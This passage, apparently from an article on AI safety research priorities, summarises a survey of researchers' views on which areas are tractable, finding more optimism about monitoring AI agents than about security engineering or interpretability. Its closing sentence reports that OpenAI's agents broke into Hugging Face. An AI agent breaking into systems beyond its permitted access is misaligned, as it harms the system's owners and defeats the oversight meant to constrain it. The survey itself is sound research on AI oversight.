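The survey offers some evidence that researchers consider both sides difficult. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that respondents thought very important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. All eight involved either practical security engineering, such as access control, or attempts to understand what happens inside models. Respondents were more hopeful about monitoring what AI agents do. Nine people gave oversight and monitoring an average tractability of 4.22, with unusually little disagreement. Respondents answered the survey more than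 a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
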